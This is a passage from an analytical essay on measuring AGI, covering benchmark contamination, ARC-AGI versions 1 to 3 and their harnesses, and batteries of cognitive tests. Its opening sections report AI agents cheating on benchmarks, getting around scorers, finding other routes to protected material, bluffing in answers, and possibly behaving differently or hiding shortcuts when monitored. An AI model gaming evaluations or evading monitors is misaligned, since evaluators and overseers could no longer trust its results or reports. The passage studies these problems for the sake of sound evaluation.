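| GPT-6 Astra | 96 | 0% |

These percentages are not a fair ranking of the models' honesty, because Luo and colleagues used existing runs with different harnesses and different access to the network and version history. Astra may have had access to fewer answers than Sol did. A task also counts as a violation if any of a model's passing attempts was a violation, so the share of individual attempts with violations may be lower. SWE-bench Pro is also the worst case in the study. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, Sol's rate was 13%.

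Fable 5 had violations on 36 tasks. Its successor, Fable 5.1, passed 24 of those tasks, at least 20 of them without a violation, and did not pass the other 12. If Fable 5 had similar abilities, counting all 36 tasks as successes would overrate it, and counting them all as failures would underrate it. However, Fable 5.1 may be the stronger model, in which case Fable 5 would have solved fewer of them without a violation.

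Agent benchmarks can also make models look worse than they are. *What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?* (Lue Chee Lip, Moraski et al., 2026) examined 125 tasks submitted for Terminal-Bench 3 that no agent had passed honestly. Only 78 appeared sound. In 14 the designer's own solution failed, in 8 technical faults caused most of the failures, and 4 could be passed only by getting around the scorer. The evidence on the remaining 21 was inconclusive. Some of the 78 may also be flawed, since the designer's solution had been run only once for 53 of them.

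It is easy to check that the designer's solution passes and an empty one fails, and doing so would catch the crudest faults. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (2026) cites an earlier finding that τ-bench, a test of agents that use software tools, counted empty responses as successes.

### Checking a single run

A benchmark's designers can remove leftover answers and improve the scorer, but they can't control whether someone later runs the test with web access, or what a more capable agent will find. Angulo and colleagues therefore treat acquired answers as a property of one run of a particular model in a particular harness at a particular time. SWE-bench Pro can't be called simply valid or invalid if Sol had violations on 68% of the tasks it passed and Astra had none. Only the people who ran the test can say what the agent could access and what it did.

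Most of the evidence is in the transcript, the record of the agent's commands and their results. Evaluators already have the transcript, whereas they would need the developer's cooperation to search the training data. Reading every transcript by hand would take too long. NIST's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* describes how CAISI had language models read them instead, giving the models a list of known kinds of cheating with examples of each.

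A transcript can show that a pass was undeserved, but a clean transcript doesn't prove that a pass was earned. Reviewers also disagree about how to classify some runs. When two researchers on Luo's team sorted 39 runs into legitimate passes, violations and other unearned passes, they agreed on 31. Their automatic judges matched them on all 31, which is encouraging, but those were presumably the easier cases. In one unearned pass, an agent claimed that an article supported its answer when it had retrieved only the article's introduction. It may have been bluffing the scorer or making things up, and the transcript didn't show which. An agent that has broken out of its environment might also have altered the transcript, so Angulo and colleagues want monitoring from outside the run as well.

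Fixing the flaw that a transcript reveals may not be enough either. On one SWE-bench Pro task, Luo and colleagues blocked the route to some protected material, and repeating the recorded exploit no longer worked. But in one of seven new attempts, an agent found another copy. After they removed that copy, no agent reached the material in four further attempts. This is good evidence that the fix works against those agents, but a more capable one might still find a way.

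Angulo and colleagues want every published score to come with a statement of these controls. Of the 21 documents in their audit that described a system that could look things up, only one fully reported a control against acquired answers. Readers would have to trust the publisher that such a statement was accurate, as they do with training data. Outside evaluators can't always publish freely either. OpenAI had to approve METR's post about Sol, although METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.

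Evaluators can also tell an agent not to cheat. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* describes CheatBench, a test from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety on which the probability of cheating ranged from 11% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78% for Grok. Mantas Mazeika, one of its creators, says that instructions such as "Do your own work" can sometimes help. Angulo and colleagues refuse to count instructions as a control, because a test's integrity can't depend on whether the system being tested obeys. Both are right, since an instruction may well reduce cheating, but evaluators can't rely on it to prove that none took place.

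### Models that recognise a test

A model may also behave differently because something in the task suggests it is a test. METR observed that Sol did a substantial amount of reasoning about the evaluation environment. Angulo and colleagues don't class recognising a test as contamination, because it doesn't give the model any answers, but it can change what a result means.

A model can't solve a hard problem merely by knowing that it is being tested, so solving one without cheating still shows ability. A failure is less informative, because a model that recognised the test might have held back.

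Claims about behaviour are more vulnerable, because a model that cheats less when it detects an evaluator will look more trustworthy than it is. Mazeika worries that training may inadvertently teach models to hide their shortcuts from monitors. METR found it somewhat reassuring that Sol's cheating was so easy to see, and says it could become more concerned if future models visibly cheated much less. By that reasoning, Astra's cheating rate of zero on SWE-bench Pro could mean that it didn't cheat, that it had no answers within reach, or that it cheated in ways the judges didn't notice. Luo and colleagues don't credit the fall in cheating to better alignment, and their judges treated every pass as legitimate unless they found evidence against it.

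## ARC-AGI: a series of tests meant as necessary conditions

François Chollet's ARC-AGI tests are the clearest attempt so far to build a benchmark that resists gaming and that every AGI should be able to pass. In 2025 the ARC Prize Foundation previewed a third version, designed around the way people learn by exploring and planning. The Decoder's *New ARC-AGI-3 benchmark shows that humans still outperform LLMs* quotes the foundation on the gap between people and AI systems: "As long as that gap remains, we do not have AGI." The foundation therefore treats success on the tests as necessary for AGI, but it made clear when it launched the third version that it doesn't consider success sufficient.

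Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills, so a test of intelligence must measure more than skill. It can show which test-takers learn faster only if they all start with about the same knowledge and get about the same practice. The ARC-AGI puzzles are designed to meet both conditions.

### The grid puzzles of versions 1 and 2

Version 1, from 2019, consists of the coloured-grid puzzles that Roitblat imagined beating. A typical puzzle gives three examples of its rule and allows two attempts at a solution. The rule might be to let shapes fall as if under gravity, or to erase everything except the largest shape.

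To equalise knowledge, the puzzles rely only on what psychologists call core knowledge. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) lists examples that children typically acquire before age four, including the idea of an object, simple arithmetic and basic topology (such as whether one shape is inside another). To equalise practice, the official test puzzles are private, and each has its own rule and too few examples for the kind of statistical learning that normally needs thousands.

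A computer can still solve some of the puzzles by brute-force program search. A programmer writes a library of basic operations, such as rotating a grid or recolouring a shape, and the computer tries combinations of them until one turns every example input into its output. With 100 operations there are only 10,000 two-step combinations, and a computer can check them all without anything we would call understanding. The winner of the first formal competition, in 2020, used this method. It solved about 20% of the private puzzles, according to *ARC-AGI-3*, and similar programs dominated for the next three years.

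Version 2, which ARC Prize released in March 2025, kept the format but used rules with more steps. With the same 100 operations, a five-step rule has 10 billion possible combinations, so brute-force search takes much more computation. The new puzzles are also harder for people, who take about five minutes on average, compared with 30 seconds for version 1.

### From 20% to more than 90%

The scores below come from different sets of puzzles and from systems with very different budgets, so they indicate the trend but can't be compared exactly.

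| Date | System | Version | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Best competition entry | 1 | about 20% |
| 2024 | Best competition entry | 1 | 53.5% |
| April 2025 | o3 (OpenAI) | 2 | 3% |
| November 2025 | Best competition entry (Nvidia team) | 2 | 24% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 1 and 2 | over 90% on each |
| December 2026 | Best competition entry (Fields Model) | 2 | 91.25% |

The o3 result comes from *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*, and the Sol result comes from Alberto's *OpenAI GPT-5.6*. Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) reports the December result, and the winning team's press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize*, gives the same figure.

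Language models that answered without reasoning first did badly on version 1 however large they became, and this was still true in March 2026. Scores rose once competitors trained models further on each puzzle's own examples, and once companies built models that write out long chains of reasoning before answering. ARC Prize claims in *ARC-AGI-3* that version 1 was the only benchmark at the time to identify precisely when this kind of reasoning arrived. ARC Prize has an obvious interest in making that claim, but the low scores before 2024 do seem to have been informative, because those models lacked something that people have, whatever else they could do.

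High scores have proved less informative. Developers may have raised them by training on dense samples of similar puzzles, and some very narrow systems do well. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a 75-million-parameter model that the company trained from scratch on ARC data. Training it and generating its answers took a little over four hours on one chip, and it solved about 76% of version 1's public evaluation puzzles. In an independent study cited in *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, 1,729 people recruited online averaged 64% on the public evaluation set. By Cognizant's own figures, the small model scored above that average, though nobody would call it generally intelligent, since it has learned only from coloured grids.

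Chollet and colleagues describe an even smaller system, CompressARC, which has 76,000 parameters and trains only on the puzzle it is solving. It solves 20% of version 1's evaluation puzzles, about the same share as the best program of 2020 solved on the private set. CompressARC is closer to what Chollet means by intelligence because it learns each rule from a few examples. But it can learn only rules of this kind, while an AGI in his sense could learn anything a person can.

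Narrow methods did poorly on version 2 at first. Cognizant's model solved only about 17% of the puzzles. Faisal reports that by December another model of almost the same size, also trained from scratch, had reached 35.69% on the public leaderboard.

### Games without instructions

Version 3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with 135 small video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and, depending on the game, can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing moves between turns, so quick reactions don't help. ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) stresses that the player gets no instructions, rules or stated goals. One game is a maze with guards and moving patrols, and nobody tells the player what the guards do or where to go. The player has to work this out by trying things, along with what counts as winning, and then use that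 knowledge on harder levels.

*ARC-AGI-3* describes several precautions against gaming. The designers avoided letters, numbers, recognisable pictures and conventions such as green for "go", so that knowledge of other games would help as little as possible. They considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate programs joined together. They also wanted random play to win a level no more than once in 10,000 tries, but allowed the first level of a game to be easier because it serves as a tutorial.

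The most important precaution in ARC-AGI-3 is its private games. Of the 135 games, 25 are public, 55 are semi-private, for testing commercial models through the companies' own interfaces, and 55 are fully private, for the competition. That is more than four private games for each public one, whereas version 2 had about ten public puzzles for each private one. The private games are also harder, and their rules deliberately overlap very little with those of the public games, so training a model on a million imitations of the public games would do little to prepare it for the private ones.

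ARC Prize never includes scores from the public games on its official leaderboard. To show why, it released a program that scores 100% on all 25 games by replaying recorded human moves.

The secrecy makes it hard for outside researchers to check the official results. *Schema* (2026), which introduces an agent for unfamiliar environments, tests it on the public games and notes that the other two sets aren't available for general academic use. Outsiders have to rely on ARC Prize to run the tests and report the results fairly.

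### Scoring by the number of actions

In version 3 it isn't enough to win. ARC Prize compares the number of actions a system takes on each level with a human baseline:

level score = (human baseline ÷ system's actions)²

If the baseline is 10 actions and the system takes 20, it scores (10/20)², or 25%. At 50 actions, five times the baseline, it would score 4%, and ARC Prize stops the attempt there to save money. ARC Prize squares the ratio to penalise trial and error. In a preview competition in 2025, the two best entries explored as many moves as they could, hoping to find a winning combination, and the better one scored 12.58%.

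Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first is worth 1/15 of the score and the fifth is worth 5/15. A system that matches the baseline on the first three levels and then gets stuck scores 6/15, or 40%. A system that finishes all five but takes twice as many actions as the baseline on every level scores 25%. A system that wins inefficiently can therefore score low, so the score is not the percentage of games a system can win.

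Only moves in the game count as actions. A system can think for any length of time between moves, or try out a thousand moves in its own simulation, without lowering its score. Counting only moves fits Chollet's definition, because moves are the experience from which the system learns, but it would be less suitable for measuring how much a system would cost to use.

At launch, all the leading models scored close to zero, and their ranking meant very little. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported in March that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led with 0.37% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had 0.25%. In April, after ARC Prize revised the scoring, Opus led with 0.50%.

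### Harnesses built for one benchmark

Developers can also raise a model's score on a particular benchmark by writing software around it, called a harness. Chollet and colleagues report that on version 2, a harness from the company Poetiq raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 31% to 54% and the cost per puzzle from $0.81 to $31. For version 3, ARC Prize decided to give every model on the official leaderboard the same short prompt and no tools, because it wanted to measure the model's intelligence and not the human intelligence that went into a harness.

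To support this decision, ARC Prize had researchers build harnesses around three of the public games, then tested the harnesses on the whole public set, the rest of which the researchers had not seen. On a variant of the game TR87, Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% without a harness and 97.1% with one from Duke University. On another game, BP35, it scored 0.0% with and without the harness. ARC Prize concluded that success on games the builders had seen doesn't carry over to games they hadn't.

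These two results don't quite support that conclusion. Neither game is among the three targets named in *ARC-AGI-3*. If that list is complete, the Duke harness worked on one unfamiliar game and failed on another, so it carried over to some extent. The results suggest instead that a harness can make a very large difference on some games and none on others. That is still a good reason to keep harnesses designed for these games off the official leaderboard, because the rankings would otherwise partly reflect the skill of the people who built the harnesses.

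ARC Prize also concluded that models have no trouble perceiving the grids, because Opus could win when it had the right strategy. But the Duke harness let the model run Python code on its record of the game, which may have helped it perceive the grid. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) argues that performance on ARC-AGI-3 depends on perception rather than planning. Its agent, which also writes code, cleared 143 of the 183 public levels in one run and typically used 77% as many actions as the human baseline on those levels. This fits the idea that a model plays well once it understands what is on the screen, though the agent played only the public games, which are easier. If perception is the main obstacle, a low score is weaker evidence of poor reasoning, as it would be for a blind person tested on coloured grids.

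### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

Models were soon scoring well above zero on the official games. Alberto reports that GPT-5.5 had scored 0.43%, and that GPT-5.6 Sol, about three months later, scored 7.8%. In September 2026 ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra on the semi-private games with two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and lets a model carry forward whatever written notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness uses the company's own features for managing a long task. In Astra's case it preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses the record when it gets long. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results for each setting of how hard the model reasons:

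| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two headline figures, 62.7% and 99.9%, are the best results from each column. Choosing the best of six results can overstate a model's performance, but it makes little difference for the Provider Adapter, where even the worst result is 96.7%.

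With the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, Astra took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and on average 51.7% fewer per level. ARC Prize says it had expected AI systems to need much more exploration than people, even in games they could win. Instead, the best models either fail to understand a game or play it about as efficiently as a person. Counting actions therefore affects these models' scores less than the designers expected, because most of the difference in scores comes from whether the models finish the levels.

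Astra was efficient in the number of actions it took, but not in cost. The 99.9% run cost $18,817 for the 55 games in the semi-private set, or about $340 per game, and the 62.7% run cost about $475 per game. ARC Prize paid its human testers roughly $13 per game attempted, before bonuses.

Some reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, notes that Sol's figure came from the Standard harness, so the fair comparison is with Astra's 62.7% on that harness. That is still an eightfold increase in about two months. But her headline overstates the harness's role. ARC Prize's description of the Provider Adapter mentions no instructions for playing the games. The adapter gives Astra back its own earlier reasoning, and Astra still has to work out the rules.

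### The case for each harness

ARC Prize defends the Standard harness because it gives a like-for-like comparison between companies. ARC Prize also believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games under these conditions, since the harness provides all the information a player needs. The Provider Adapter gives each company's models different help, and the reasoning it preserves is hidden, so outsiders can't see what a model is relying on.

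The argument for the Provider Adapter is that people remember their earlier thinking as they play the games. Under the Standard harness, a model loses its hidden reasoning after every move and has to reconstruct its plan from its notes. A person who forgot everything but their notes after each move would probably do badly too. On games that Astra solved with both harnesses at the same effort setting, ARC Prize found that the Provider Adapter runs were about 3.66 times as fast and used 49% fewer tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. Astra was therefore probably spending much of its effort under the Standard harness on repeating earlier reasoning.

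Astra's scores in the table also suggest that the Standard harness partly tests note-taking. Astra scored 35.2% with no reasoning effort and 17.5% with low effort, but extra reasoning shouldn't halve the score if the harness measures only how well a model can learn a game. ARC Prize doesn't explain the result. One guess is that a model with no hidden reasoning has to think in its visible reply, which it can keep, while a model on low effort may do that thinking in hidden reasoning, which the harness discards.

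The Standard harness seems better for ranking models, and the Provider Adapter better for finding out whether a model can learn the games at all. The second purpose matters more for a necessary condition, because a system fails the condition only if it really lacks the ability. Nearly all of Astra's failures disappear when it can remember its own reasoning, which suggests that it has the ability. Success with the Duke harness doesn't show the same thing, because researchers built that harness around a few of these games.

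In April, ARC Prize had predicted that the best general ideas from outside harnesses would end up in the companies' own products. That makes the boundary between model and harness hard to maintain. If OpenAI built the Provider Adapter's features into the model, so that they also worked under the Standard harness, critics could no longer attribute the score to a harness, even though the system would be doing the same thing.

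Later models show the same gap. According to Faisal, in the December results GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a Provider Adapter and 70.3% on the Standard harness, while Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5% and 49.8%, respectively. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led on the Standard harness with 81.2%. With the adapters, version 3 is close to saturation and can no longer separate the best models.

### How strong the evidence from Astra is

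Astra's score of 99.9% on private games rules out the crudest kinds of gaming, because random play almost never wins and Astra can't have memorised the moves unless the semi-private games leaked. Astra also seems to work out the rules as it plays. In the notes it kept under the Standard harness, it invented a compact notation for each game, with entries such as "retract10 to2" for a planned change to one of the coloured mechanisms. In a third harness, where it could run code, it wrote a maze solver for the game with the guards, then added separate programs for combat and for the patrols.

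It is unclear whether Astra had practised on similar games. ARC Prize wants its leaderboard to cover only systems that nobody has prepared for the test, but it can't inspect OpenAI's training data, and its post about Astra doesn't discuss what the model was trained on. A developer that had seen the 25 public games could generate thousands of others with unfamiliar rules and hidden goals. Practising on these would help less if the private games were unlike the public ones, but it might still teach a model general habits for this format, such as testing every key first.

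The competition gives some idea of how much preparation can raise scores. Faisal reports that Tufa Labs won the December contest with 72.56% on version 3, using a system that can run offline. Contestants build their agents for these games, a practice ARC Prize tries to exclude from the official leaderboard. The score comes from a different set of private games, so it isn't directly comparable with Astra's. But if specially built agents can score this high within nine months of the launch, systems without general intelligence may soon do very well on version 3. A high score from a model that might have been prepared for the test is therefore only moderate evidence of general intelligence.

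### OpenAI's claims and ARC Prize's reply

OpenAI's announcement of Astra highlighted the 99.9% score, according to EconoTimes (2026). At the launch, the company's president, Greg Brockman, said it was not unreasonable to believe that we are now in the AGI era, and closed with "Welcome to the AGI era." Bauschard (2026), in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, notes that this isn't an official declaration that OpenAI has built AGI. He reads it as a historical claim, like saying that the smartphone era began with the first smartphone, however limited.

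ARC Prize called Astra's results a major milestone and meaningful progress towards generalisation, but repeated that saturating the benchmark would not be "proof of achieving AGI". The games have a narrow format, deterministic rules and fixed goals, while the real world is more complex and open-ended.

These positions are less opposed than they sound, partly because the two organisations define AGI differently. OpenAI's charter requires a system to outperform humans at most economically valuable work, and very little of that work consists of solving abstract games. EconoTimes notes that OpenAI reported no result for Astra on GDPval, a test of economically valuable work. So the ARC-AGI-3 score is weak support for a claim about AGI in OpenAI's sense. The score is more relevant in Chollet's sense, because it removes a good reason to deny that Astra was AGI. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance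 on ARC-AGI-3* said of its data on human players: "We do not yet have AGI. This dataset is the receipt." Once a model matches those players, the dataset is no longer evidence that AGI hasn't been reached, though the match doesn't establish that it has.

### Whether every generally intelligent system could pass

ARC Prize announced version 3 with the line "Humans score 100%." This means that each game can be solved by some people, though not necessarily by a typical person. Ten members of the public tried each game, and *ARC-AGI-3* explains that a game was eligible if at least two of them completed every level. Many games had six or more successful players, but if only two of ten people solve a game, most people presumably can't, at least within the 20 to 30 minutes they were given.

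Such a small sample also lets through some games that are harder than their test results suggest. If only one person in ten could solve a game, at least two of ten testers would still solve it about 26% of the time. ARC Prize tested 414 candidate games to get its final 135, so a few of those 135 may have passed because one or two testers happened to be well suited to them.

The human baseline is also harder to beat than the average player, because ARC Prize ranks only the people who finished a level and uses the one in the middle, or just above it. If five of ten people finish, the baseline is the third-best of the ten. This makes Astra's efficiency more impressive, since it beat the typical successful player, rather than the typical player overall, on 96% of levels.

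But it also means an ordinary person would probably not score 100%. Someone who finished every level at the baseline would, but anyone who got stuck in a few games would lose points for each unfinished level. On version 2, where ARC Prize likewise required that at least two people had solved each puzzle, the average person scored 60%, according to *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*. On version 1, the two people who tried the private puzzles scored 97% and 98%, but people recruited online averaged far less on the public ones.

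ARC Prize calls real people "our only proof point of general intelligence". If that is right, and many people would score well below 100%, then a score of 100% can't be a necessary condition of general intelligence. Chollet could answer that an AGI must be able to acquire any skill that *some* human can, which would make every game a fair requirement. But that is a higher standard than the ordinary idea of human-level intelligence, because no one person has every ability found among humans.

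A lower threshold is easier to defend. A system that scores below 1%, as every leading model did in March 2026, is far worse at learning these games than nearly any adult who can see the screen. Those scores were good evidence that the models weren't AGIs in Chollet's sense. The evidence weakens as a system's score approaches an ordinary person's, and a score between that level and 100% hardly counts against the system. ARC Prize could show where that range begins by publishing the average score of all its testers, including those who failed, next to the 100% figure.

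### A new version whenever one is solved

ARC Prize says that its tests measure the remaining gap between AI and people, and that this gap by definition keeps changing. In December 2024 Chollet gave a criterion for ending the series. Chollet and colleagues quote him as saying that AGI will be here when it becomes impossible to create tasks that are "easy for regular humans but hard for AI". Until then, the organization intends to look for such tasks and turn them into new tests. Faisal reports that ARC Prize plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027.

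No score on a single version of ARC-AGI would show that a model is AGI, because each version is meant only as a necessary condition. One could object that this lets ARC Prize answer any score by releasing another test, but that follows from the logic of necessary conditions and isn't a trick. Similarly, a doctor who rules out one disease hasn't shown that the patient is healthy, and can reasonably order another test.

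Chollet's criterion also has content, since it would be met if capable designers kept trying and failing to find tasks that ordinary people can do and AI can't. But a failed search can't show that finding such tasks is impossible, because the designers may have looked in the wrong place. The criterion also doesn't specify how long they should search.

How long each version lasts is easier to observe. Version 1 remained difficult for about five years. Models passed 90% on version 2 about sixteen months after its release, and Astra reached 99.9% on version 3 in less than six months. These intervals suggest the gap is closing, but they would also shrink if companies put more effort into each new version as the series became famous.

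A more useful result would be a model's score on a new version before its developer could prepare for it. So far, success on old versions has been a poor guide to this. Sol had passed 90% on versions 1 and 2 when it scored 7.8% on version 3, even though version 3 had already been out for months. A model that was trained before a new version's release and matched ordinary people on it at the first attempt would be much better evidence of general learning ability than a score of 99.9% on a test that developers have had time to study. Such a result would also answer the objection, because everyone could agree in advance that it counted. A single success might be luck, or the new version might happen to suit the model, but several in a row would be hard to explain in either way.

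ARC-AGI-4 may not test a necessary condition for AGI. Faisal says it will target what its organisers call the invention gap, with tasks that require genuinely new ideas. Most people rarely have such ideas, so the tasks might not meet Chollet's criterion of being easy for regular humans. If ordinary people can't do the tasks, a model that fails them may still be as generally intelligent as an ordinary person.

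## Batteries of many tests and a single score for generality

If a single test can measure only one necessary condition of general intelligence, an obvious response is to give a system many tests. Psychologists call a collection of tests of different abilities a battery. A narrow system might pass any one test in a battery but is less likely to pass all of them. How much less likely depends on why the system passes the individual tests.

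### Ten passes

In the earlier example, generally intelligent systems pass a test 95% of the time and other systems pass it 50% of the time, so a pass multiplies the odds of general intelligence by 1.9. Suppose a system passes ten such tests, and that for either kind of system, passing one test doesn't change the chance of passing the others. The ten passes then multiply the odds by 1.9<sup>10</sup>, or about 600, which raises an initial probability of 10% to nearly 99%.

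Now suppose that half of the systems without general intelligence have been trained for the whole battery and pass all ten tests, while the other half pass none. Each test on its own is as informative as before, since half of these systems still pass it. But a system without general intelligence that passes the first test must be one of the trained ones, which pass all the others too, so the other nine passes are no further evidence of general intelligence. They even count slightly against it, because a generally intelligent system passes all ten tests only about 60% of the time (0.95<sup>10</sup>), while the trained systems never fail. The ten passes together multiply the odds of general intelligence by only about 1.2 (60% ÷ 50%), less than a single pass would, and raise its probability from 10% to about 12%.

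A common cause of passing can greatly weaken the evidence from a battery even when it is rare. If 5% of narrow systems had training that let them pass every test, and the rest passed each test about half the time by independent luck, ten passes would multiply the odds that a system is general by about 12. More tests of the same kind wouldn't help, because as long as 5% of narrow systems pass everything, passes can't multiply the odds by more than 20. Designers therefore gain more from tests that fail in different ways, with different authors, formats and scorers, than from a longer battery of similar ones.

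### Every possible environment

Legg and Hutter's measure of universal intelligence is an extreme case of a battery, because it includes every environment a computer could simulate. In each one, the system chooses actions, and the environment returns observations and rewards. *Universal Intelligence* gives the example of a game in which a player guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed, and keeps the coins if the guess is right. With fair coins, the best strategy is to guess one head every time. A more capable player would also keep track of the results and change strategy if the coins turned out to be biased.

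The measure adds up a system's results in all the environments:

universal intelligence = sum over every environment *μ* of 2<sup>−*K*(*μ*)</sup> × *V*(*μ*)

*V*(*μ*) is the total reward the system can expect in environment *μ*, which can't exceed 1. *K*(*μ*) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it. An environment with a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024, and each additional bit halves it. Legg and Hutter explain in *Tests of Machine Intelligence* (2007) that equal weights are impossible because there are infinitely many environments, with no limit on their complexity.

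Nobody can calculate the result exactly, because it requires an infinite sum and there is no general method for finding the shortest program. Confirming that a program is the shortest would require ruling out every shorter one, but some of those run forever, and no procedure can always tell which. A practical version would test a system on a large sample of simulated environments and combine the results.

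The weights largely determine what such a test would measure. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that a system's score depends almost entirely on environments with a complexity of 100 bits or less, even though almost all environments are more complex than that. A hundred bits is about as much information as a dozen typed characters, so an environment as complicated as a stranger's kitchen would presumably count for almost nothing.

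The weights also depend on the programming language, since a program that is short in one language may be long in another. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) showed that, in a suitable language, any fixed behaviour that a computer could carry out, such as always pressing the same button, can score arbitrarily close to the maximum. The language is chosen so that a very short program describes an environment that stops all rewards for ever as soon as a system departs from that behaviour. A suitable language can also bring the score of AIXI, the theoretical agent that gets the highest possible score under the original weights, arbitrarily close to the minimum. The paper concluded that the measure, which Hutter had helped to invent, is "entirely subjective".

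The result shows that a designer who includes every environment must still decide how much each one counts, because the mathematics doesn't determine the weights. Leike and Hutter knew of no natural choice of language that would determine them. The result doesn't show that all weightings are equally reasonable, since nobody would choose the language it relies on in practice.

### Ten abilities from human psychology

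Hendrycks and colleagues instead based their list on a theory of human cognitive abilities. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) describes the theory as a hierarchy with general intelligence at the top, 16 broad abilities below it, and more than 80 narrow ones at the bottom. Psychologists built it using factor analysis, a statistical method that finds groups of test scores that rise and fall together and attributes each group to a shared ability.

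Hendrycks and colleagues specify tasks for each of their ten abilities, but not a fixed set of questions. People grade a system themselves, using the best tests available at the time. This gives some protection against contamination, because graders can reword a question or write a similar one, but two graders may arrive at different totals. Each ability is worth 10 points:

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
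|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics but none for storing memories, which includes recalling a grocery list from earlier in the day. Newer models may do much better, but progress on puzzles like ARC-AGI would barely affect the total. Hendrycks and colleagues count these puzzles under on-the-spot reasoning, where GPT-5 already had 7 of 10 points, so perfect reasoning would have raised its total only from 57% to 60%.

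They say that 100% represents a "highly proficient" person who has mastered everything on the list. This is a higher standard than having a degree, and many graduates would presumably fall short of it. A deaf person could lose up to 12 points on tasks that involve sound and still be as generally intelligent as anyone else. A score of 100% therefore isn't necessary for general intelligence in the ordinary sense.

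### Profiles compared with a human sample

In March 2026, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues at Google DeepMind, including Legg, proposed a different battery in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*. They argue that existing efforts, including those of Chollet and of Hendrycks and colleagues, don't cover the full breadth of human cognition and lack robust comparisons with human performance.

Their own list also has ten entries, which they call faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring and controlling one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, require several of the basic ones to work together.

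Evaluators would give a system private tasks for each faculty, in various formats, and have an independent party check the tasks and the results. They would give the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools, to a demographically representative sample of adults who had at least finished secondary school. The result would be a profile showing the percentage of these adults the system beats on each faculty, with no overall score.

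The paper profiles three imaginary systems and no real ones. It reports large gaps in the available tests of attention, learning, metacognition and social cognition, and says that many of the good tests for other faculties are public. So it is a plan for a battery, and we can't yet tell how well the battery would work.

Burnell and colleagues say that a system below the human median on even one faculty has significant cognitive weaknesses. Most people do too by that standard, since only one person in eleven is above the median on all ten faculties if scores follow a bell curve and every pair of faculties has a correlation of 0.5. A system that falls slightly below the median on one faculty may therefore be as general as most people. A system that does worse than 99% of people on one faculty is much more likely to lack something important, and a profile of scores shows which is the case.

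Evaluators who used the two frameworks could disagree about the same system. For example, an assistant might save notes to a file and search them the next day. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including its built-in tools, and measure what it can do regardless of how it does it, so the notes might count as memory. Hendrycks and colleagues call the use of search tools and very long prompts "capability contortions", because these techniques can hide the lack of real long-term memory. They expect long prompts to fail on tasks that require days or weeks of accumulated experience.

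Evaluators could settle part of this disagreement by giving the assistant work that depends on what happened over several weeks. If the assistant does as well as a person, it is hard to see what important ability it lacks. But, as Burnell and colleagues point out, allowing every tool would spoil some tests, such as a test of historical knowledge whose answers a system could look up on the web.

### Why human tests can be short

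A psychologist can estimate someone's general ability in an hour or two because people who do well in one broad ability tend to do well in others. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, describes this pattern, which psychologists call the positive manifold. If every pair of tests in a very large pool has a correlation of 0.5, people's averages on ten of the tests will have a correlation of about 0.95 with their averages on the whole pool, so there is little reason to give the rest.

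This shortcut relies on facts about people. Someone who is excellent at calculus can nearly always remember what they did yesterday, so an examiner doesn't need to test their memory, but the same inference would have been wrong about GPT-5.

AI models show a positive manifold too, but it may have a different cause. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) describes a study in which Ilić and Gignac analysed the scores of 591 models. The average correlation between tests was 0.73, and a single factor, which they named "Artificial General Ability", accounted for about 66% of the variation. However, they couldn't get an acceptable fit when they grouped the tests according to the theory of human abilities that Hendrycks and colleagues use, so the boundaries between human abilities may not be the right ones for language models.

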